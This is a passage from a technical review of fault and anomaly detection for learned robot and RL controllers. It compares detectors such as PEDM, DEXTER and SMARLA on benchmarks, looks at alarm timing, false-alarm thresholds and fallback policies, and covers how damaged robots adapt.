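| Breakout, late readings | 0.662 | 0.680 | 0.540 |
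| Breakout, one action altered | 0.897 | 0.894 | 0.600 |
| Acrobot, one action altered | 0.622 | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| Lunar Lander, all movements enlarged | 0.803 | 0.805 | 0.790 |
| Lunar Lander, gradual enlargement | 0.720 | 0.724 | 0.729 |

In the rows with one altered action, the version without commands surprisingly did just as well in Breakout, even though Mittag and colleagues designed that fault to favour detectors that use the commands. They attribute this to the policies nearly always choosing the same action in the same state, which lets a model given only the state infer the command. The commands should help more when a policy behaves more randomly.

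The commands made a big difference only for late readings on the lander, and this may result from how the researchers created the fault.

### Faults in recordings and faults in live runs

To simulate late readings, the researchers took a recording of a healthy run and replaced each reading after onset with an earlier one, leaving the commands unchanged. With a ten-step delay, for example, the edited readings are a healthy run played ten steps late. A detector that receives only the readings has nothing to find after the initial jump, which fits its score of 0.517. A detector that also receives the commands can detect that they are ten steps ahead of the readings.

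In a live run, the policy would choose its commands from the late readings, so each command would suit the reading it came with. But the lander would be responding to commands that suited an even earlier state, so its movements would no longer follow the healthy pattern, and even a detector that doesn't see the commands could notice this. If the policy always chooses the same action for the same reading, the commands would add no information. The lander might also start to swing, which would make the fault easier for every detector to find. The best score for late readings in the first benchmark, 0.697, may therefore understate how well detectors would do in a live run.

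Editing a recording probably makes other faults, such as the biased sensor on the cart, too easy to detect. The direction of the error depends on the fault and the policy, so no single correction would fix the published scores.

Mittag and colleagues edited recordings so that every detector would receive exactly the same data and differences between the detectors' scores could not come from the policy's response. But their sensor results show only how well detectors recognise altered data. In the main ranking of the ACTI study, three of the four faults were edits of this kind, and only the stuck actuator affected what the agent did next.

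### Tests by other groups and on physical robots

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew wrote both studies, and in the second they tested their own detector on their own benchmark. They reported that their central idea, the reverse model, brought no benefit, which somewhat eases the concern about bias. Confirmation from other groups would still be valuable.

In the comparison by Nasvytis and colleagues, the policy acted on the faulty readings. PEDM was close to chance on time-correlated sensor noise but detected severe disturbances in CartPole with AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 and alarms within three steps. DEXTER scored no more than 0.71 on the same disturbances. These results partly agree with the lander results, since in both, detectors that predict the effect of a command work well when the dynamics change, and other methods work better for some sensor faults.

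*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) repeated many of these tests with a much simpler detector. It replaces DEXTER's 794 statistics with two: the average of the last ten readings and a measure of how close the latest reading is to the others. On time-correlated sensor noise in CartPole, at the middle noise level with one-step correlation, the simpler detector scored 0.96, compared with 0.89 for DEXTER and 0.60 for PEDM. It trained in about two seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes.

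The comparison is not fully independent, because *DEEDEE* shares an author with the DEXTER paper and reuses that paper's tests and before-and-after labels. Some of DEEDEE's results also suggest drift. In Reacher, its AUROC was the same for minor and severe disturbances in four of the five types. For example, it was 0.72 for both a small and a large change in body mass. A detector that responded to the change itself should do better when the change is larger.

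Most evidence from robots concerns failed tasks rather than injected faults. *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation* (2025) compares several autoencoders that monitor signals such as force and torque. The autoencoders detected failures in cabling and screwing, such as misaligned parts and blocked targets, with AUROCs above 0.96. The robots used conventional controllers or a diffusion policy, which usually learns from demonstrations. A misaligned screw may also be much easier to detect from contact forces than a weakening motor is from position readings.

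The study of drones with shortened propeller blades comes closer to the faults in question because the experimenters controlled the damage, but it did not compare the detectors discussed here.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) tests monitors that read the internal activity of robot policies, and shows how far their scores can fall between a simulator and a real robot. On one set of simulated tasks, every monitor separated failed attempts from successful ones perfectly. On a physical robot, the best of the monitors specified in advance scored 0.84, with an uncertainty range of 0.64 to 1.00.

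The robot data included only eight successful attempts, so the researchers tested whether the small sample explained the monitor's low scores. When they cut the simulated data for another policy to the same size, the median AUROC was still 0.86 to 1.00, compared with 0.70 and 0.60 for the corresponding monitor on the robot's two tasks. One likely reason for the gap is that the operator stopped failing attempts early, so each recording had only about two seconds of failure for the monitor to detect.

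## From an alarm to a safe outcome

An alarm prevents harm only if it sounds early enough and the machine then does something safer than carry on. AUROC doesn't measure either of these conditions. To judge whether a detection delay is short enough, one must also know when the accident would have happened. For example, an alarm 12 steps after onset is useless if the robot would fall after ten.

### Alarms in time to save the box

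In their 2024 paper, Haider and colleagues measured whether alarms come in time. They trained a policy to control a simulated robot arm that picks up a box from a table and moves it to a target. The policy succeeded in 99 of 100 ordinary runs. They then froze it and changed the task in five ways, with 100 runs for each:

- The box is twice as large in every dimension.
- The box is 20 times as heavy.
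- A sphere replaces the box.
- The box starts close to the edge of the table.
- The box slides sideways at 25 centimetres per second.

A run counted as critical if the object had one of the harmful falls described earlier. A run could finish the task and still be critical. With the heavy box, the policy reached the target in 82 runs, but 30 runs were critical, so at least 12 runs that reached the target were also critical.

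Haider and colleagues replayed each critical run to find out which drops an alarm could have prevented. Working backwards from the drop, they tried replacing the policy at each step with a fallback that leaves every motor still, until they found a step where the switch prevented the drop.

| Change | Critical runs | Preventable by freezing | Average warning needed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 52 | 51 | 12.6 |
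| Heavier box | 30 | 30 | 18.9 |
| Sphere | 36 | 32 | 16.3 |
| Box near the edge | 12 | 11 | 9.9 |
| Sliding box | 68 | 27 | 20.2 |

Freezing could have prevented 151 of the 198 drops. Most of the others involved the sliding box, which presumably falls off the table whether or not the robot moves.

The paper's definitions of an "unknown" event largely match those described earlier, based on states, trajectories, dynamics, hidden context or expected reward. It adds that a new kind of object or a new task can also make an event unknown. Haider and colleagues built detectors for three of these definitions: a nearest-neighbour method for unfamiliar states, an LSTM for unfamiliar sequences of states, and PEDM for a changed transition function. They set each alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs.

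The table lists the results for nearest neighbour, LSTM and PEDM, in that order. For the AUROC, every step of a disturbed run counts as abnormal. In the next column, an alarm counts only if it sounded while freezing could still have prevented the drop. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Change | AUROC | Drops caught in time | Alarms in runs without a drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger box | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 43 / 49 / 51 of 52 | 48 / 47 / 47 of 48 |
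| Heavier box | 0.76 / 0.77 / 0.78 | 3 / 4 / 13 of 30 | 28 / 38 / 39 of 70 |
| Sphere | 0.97 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 21 / 25 / 29 of 36 | 62 / 62 / 63 of 64 |
| Box near the edge | 0.83 / 0.73 / 0.77 | 11 / 8 / 9 of 12 | 76 / 62 / 46 of 88 |
| Sliding box | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 12 / 22 / 20 of 68 | 32 / 32 / 32 of 32 |

The three detectors have nearly the same average AUROC (0.90, 0.89 and 0.90), but PEDM caught 122 drops in time, compared with 108 for the LSTM and 90 for the nearest-neighbour detector. Much of PEDM's advantage comes from the heavy box. The robot's observations do not include the box's weight, so nothing looks unusual until the arm tries to move it, and PEDM is the only one of the three that compares the movement with the command. The nearest-neighbour detector did best when the box was near the edge, where the position itself is unusual.

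All three detectors also raised alarms in at least three quarters of the 302 disturbed runs that ended without a drop. These alarms were correct as signs of novelty, because the task had changed. But for an operator who only wants to prevent drops, they were false alarms, and freezing the arm in those runs would have interrupted the work needlessly. Haider and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection is very sensitive but not very specific as a safety measure.

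The figures for drops caught in time may be slightly too high. Haider and colleagues searched backwards only until they found one step at which freezing worked, and they counted any earlier alarm as a success. But an alarm can come too early, because an arm that freezes before it has gripped the sliding box cannot keep it on the table. They also calculated these results from the alarm times, without letting a detector trigger the fallback during a run.

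### Predicting harm directly

A monitor can also learn to predict the accident itself. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, trained one on recorded runs labelled safe or unsafe. The monitor reads the agent's Q-values, which are its estimates of the future reward for each available action:

1. It divides each Q-value by a constant and rounds up. States with the same rounded values for every action form one group. In CartPole, this reduced 424,962 recorded states to 1,659 groups.
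2. It describes the run so far as a list of ones and zeros, showing which groups the agent has visited.
3. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, turns the list into a probability that the run will end unsafely.
4. The alarm sounds when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for this probability, calculated from the disagreement among the trees, exceeds 50%.

Zolfagharian and colleagues tested the monitor on 1,000 new runs of each of three tasks. A run was unsafe if the cart went too far from the centre in CartPole, if the car crossed the left border in MountainCar, or if a simulated car on a highway hit another vehicle.

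| Task | Unsafe runs predicted | Alarms in safe runs | Average steps left before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99 of 99 | 11 of 901 | 104.5 |
| MountainCar | 132 of 132 | 2 of 868 | 74.2 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 of 941 | 3.1 |

The first two results are excellent, but on the highway the monitor missed nearly a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting until the lower end of the interval exceeds 50%. In CartPole, this eliminated all 11 false alarms and still left an average of 83 steps of warning. On the highway, it removed only eight of the 46.

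These false-alarm counts are not comparable with those for the robot arm, because Zolfagharian and colleagues used ordinary runs and Haider and colleagues used disturbed ones. Zolfagharian and colleagues injected no faults. Their agents occasionally failed anyway, and the monitor learned to recognise when a familiar kind of failure was approaching.

Such a monitor could fail when a fault occurs, because Q-values reflect how the machine worked in training. If a motor dies, the agent may still assign a high Q-value to using it. The monitor also needs examples of harm. Its training used 215 unsafe runs in CartPole and 222 on the highway, and such runs are much easier to produce in a simulator than on a real machine.

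When a run reaches a group of states that is missing from the training data, Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest that the monitor could either stop the agent or ignore the group. They chose to ignore it, since this rarely happened in their tests. It might happen often after a fault, and it would then be useful to add a novelty detector. The harm predictor could handle familiar dangers, and the novelty detector could signal when the harm predictor's output may no longer apply.

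In these tests, every run continued to its end after the alarm, so the remaining steps are the time someone would have had to intervene. The backward search that Haider and colleagues used for the robot arm would be one way to find out whether intervening would have worked.

### The cost of false alarms

At a false-alarm rate of 5% per step, a healthy run of 1,000 steps contains about 50 false alarms. If they come in groups of ten, the operator gets about five interruptions instead of 50, but almost every run will still have at least one.

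Suppose the operator will accept a false alarm in one of every 100 healthy runs. If steps are independent, the false-alarm rate per step must be about one in 100,000. Finding an alarm threshold that achieves this rate from individual scores takes several hundred thousand normal steps, but thirty recorded runs of 500 steps provide at most 15,000.

It is easier to set the threshold per run, as DEXTER+C does, so that the steps need not be independent. One records n healthy runs, notes the highest score in each, and uses the k-th highest of these n numbers as the threshold. If the next healthy run is interchangeable with the recorded ones, then

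P(false alarm during the run) = k / (n + 1)

Setting the threshold at the highest score from 99 recorded runs gives a false alarm in 1% of healthy runs, and setting it at the fifth highest gives one in 5%. The recorded runs must be as long and as varied as the real ones. PEDM originally used only five held-out runs to set its threshold. With five runs, the formula implies that even a threshold at the highest score gives a false alarm in one healthy run out of six.

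A stricter threshold delays alarms, as PEDM's slow responses showed in the lander tests by Mittag and colleagues. When faults are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate. If a fault strikes one run in 1,000, a monitor that catches every fault but also raises an alarm in 1% of healthy runs will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Müller and colleagues warn of "alert fatigue", in which people stop taking alarms seriously, and of frequent switching between policies. The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what the alarm does. A robot that only saves a recording for later inspection can tolerate far more false alarms than one that stops a production line.

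### Robust policies and unnoticed changes

Müller and colleagues argue that a change may need to be detected even when the policy can cope with it, and describe what they call the generalisation-detection dilemma. Developers often make a policy robust by training it to ignore whatever does not affect its task. They may randomly vary the training environment, alter the policy's input images, or train it to treat two states alike when they lead to similar rewards and next states.

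The reward determines what counts as irrelevant, and it is hard to write a reward that covers every task and safety constraint. A policy may therefore discard information that matters to people, as with the car that ignores the forest fire. It may also remain skilful in unfamiliar surroundings while pursuing the wrong objective. Müller and colleagues similarly worry that an agent that adapts to every new situation can come to treat a dangerous one as normal.

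One reply is that the policy and the detector can be separate, so that the policy ignores the smoke while the detector reports it. Müller and colleagues favour this combination themselves. How well it works depends on the detector's inputs. PEDM learns from states and commands so, unlike MDX, it can keep information that the policy discards.

A separate detector still needs a description of normal operation. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for a four-legged robot whose torso mass varied from five kilograms below to ten kilograms above the usual value. A detector fitted to those training runs would presumably accept an extra ten kilograms as normal, while one fitted only to runs with the usual mass might report it.

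Müller and colleagues leave open whether training for robustness makes detection worse, but experiments by Gravina and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that robustness and detection can improve together. In simulation, a random joint lost power at a random moment, and the policy had to keep the robot walking without being told which joint it was. Training encouraged the policy's internal summary of its recent readings to match a summary computed with full knowledge of the fault. Giving the policy one previous observation as well as the current one produced the largest gain in both reward and the match between the summaries, while longer histories added little.

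This makes sense because a robot with a failed knee joint has to walk differently, so its policy needs information about the fault, whereas a car driving past a fire does not have to change anything. The dilemma therefore seems more serious for changes that a policy can safely ignore than for faults that force it to behave differently. Testing this directly would require running the same detector on an ordinary policy and a robust one under the same faults, which Gravina and colleagues did not do.

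### Stopping, switching or calling for help

Stopping is the simplest response. It suits a robot arm that can hold still, and the robot-arm results show that stopping can prevent most drops if the alarm is early. But stopping requires a safe state to stop in, which a drone in mid-air or a car in the fast lane does not have.

Such machines need a fallback policy that keeps them under control. Haider and colleagues describe an earlier design in which a monitor switches control between the learned component and a safe fallback. Its designers argued that only the fallback would then need safety certification, but they left the monitor's design for later work. This is a large gap, because a certified fallback is useless if the monitor never activates it. The fallback must also not rely on the broken part. For example, the walking robot uses only its body sensors when its depth images become unreliable.

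A machine can have several specialised policies instead of one cautious fallback. *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* trains a specialist for each of the four conditions described earlier and uses the diagnosed fault to choose among them. In simulation, the specialists earned more reward than a single network when legs failed, and the gap was largest when two hind legs failed. Specialists with layers of 32 units performed about as well as a single network with layers of 128, which matters for robots with limited computing power.

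When the researchers switched off both hind legs of a real Unitree Go2, it dragged itself across flat ground back to its starting point. With one hind leg disabled, it crossed rocky terrain on the other three. The paper gives no success counts. The approach also needs much more simulation as the list of faults grows, because each specialist learns only from simulated robots with its own fault. With four conditions, each specialist learned from only a quarter of the more than 16,000 simulated robots. A wrong diagnosis can also select the wrong specialist, so a general fallback may work better for faults outside the list.

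Handing control to a person makes sense when the machine can wait. In the robot-arm tests, freezing had to begin 10 to 20 steps before the drop on average. At the simulator's standard rate of 25 actions per second, this is less than a second, too short for someone to understand the situation and take over. A practical arrangement is for the machine to stop or slow down automatically and then call the operator to decide whether to resume, though this works only if the operator still trusts the alarm.

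### Adapting to the damage

A robot far from any operator may have to keep working while damaged. Intelligent Trial and Error, which Antoine Cully and colleagues introduced in 2015, uses a precomputed library of behaviours to guide a few tests after the damage occurs. *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (2026) points out that every gait a robot tries changes its pose, speed and contact with the ground. A gait that looks good in a short test may therefore perform differently when the robot keeps using it.

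Rapid motor adaptation, which Ashish Kumar and colleagues published in 2021, avoids these trials. A network trained in simulation infers the robot's hidden condition from its recent observations, and the policy uses the result immediately. Many recent fault-tolerant robots work this way.

*FT-WBC* comes close to measuring how much a diagnosis helps. It controls a four-legged robot with an arm. In the example shown, its fault estimator identified the failed leg joint within about 0.05 seconds, or two to three control steps. A second module changes the robot's posture so that it does not lean on the damaged leg when the arm reaches. The table gives the percentage of simulated runs in which the robot did not fall, averaged over the tested joints.

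| Controller | Joint at 10% strength | Joint without power |
|---|---|---|
| No fault tolerance | 37.5 | 29.4 |
| Legs receive no fault estimate | 67.7 | 52.5 |
| No posture module | 90.2 | 70.3 |
| Full system | 91.8 | 80.8 |

In these tests, giving the policy that controls the legs a fault estimate raised survival by 24 percentage points when a joint was weakened and by 28 when it was dead. But the policy had been trained with such faults, and an estimate would help much less if the policy had not learned to use it. Even the full system fell in about a third of the runs when a front calf joint lost power.

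The policy trained by Gravina and colleagues needs neither an alarm nor a named diagnosis. It kept a real 68-kilogram robot walking on flat ground after a knee motor lost power. In simulation, the robot often switched to a three-legged gait after a knee failure, but it could still make some use of the damaged leg after a hip failure. Heavy robots are a harder test than the small ones used in most such experiments because they cannot avoid falling by taking quick, small steps.

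Recovery times vary with the machine and the method. Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues (2026) report in *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* that soft-actuated systems adapted to cuts, burns and repairs in under a minute, and in the best cases fully recovered their original performance. The materials help because their actuators fail gradually and a few discrete numbers can describe the damage, an advantage that rigid robots lack.

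*Stability-Aligned Residual Adaptation for Rapid Recovery from Dynamics Shifts* (2026) adds a learned correction to an existing controller without information about what has changed. In tests on a real robot arm whose actuators were weakened or made to ignore small commands, the correction shortened recovery by up to 19.5%, with ten trials per condition. It helped less with the most severe faults, because no correction can restore strength that the actuators have lost.

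The most complete sequence from alarm to recovery among these examples uses a mathematical model of the machine instead of a learned policy. In *Rotor-Failure-Aware Quadrotors Flight in Unknown Environments* (2025), a drone detects a failed rotor, adjusts its control and plans a new route that allows for the damage. It flew through cluttered rooms and unfamiliar forest, even though losing a rotor makes the drone spin rapidly. Learned controllers for machines with well-understood physics have to compete with systems like this.

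Such demonstrations can make recovery look more dependable than it is. *Nine Trials to Recover* (2026), a benchmark for damaged soft robots, therefore calls for researchers to report how many physical trials a recovery took, include failed trials in the results, and test on damage they did not use during development. By that standard, ten trials per condition on the robot arm are more informative than a video of one successful walk.

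In the hardware tests described here, researchers chose and triggered the faults, so the tests cannot measure how often learned controllers fail in regular service. Estimating that rate would require the number of operating hours, a log of every alarm and intervention, and a count of accidents that happened without an alarm.
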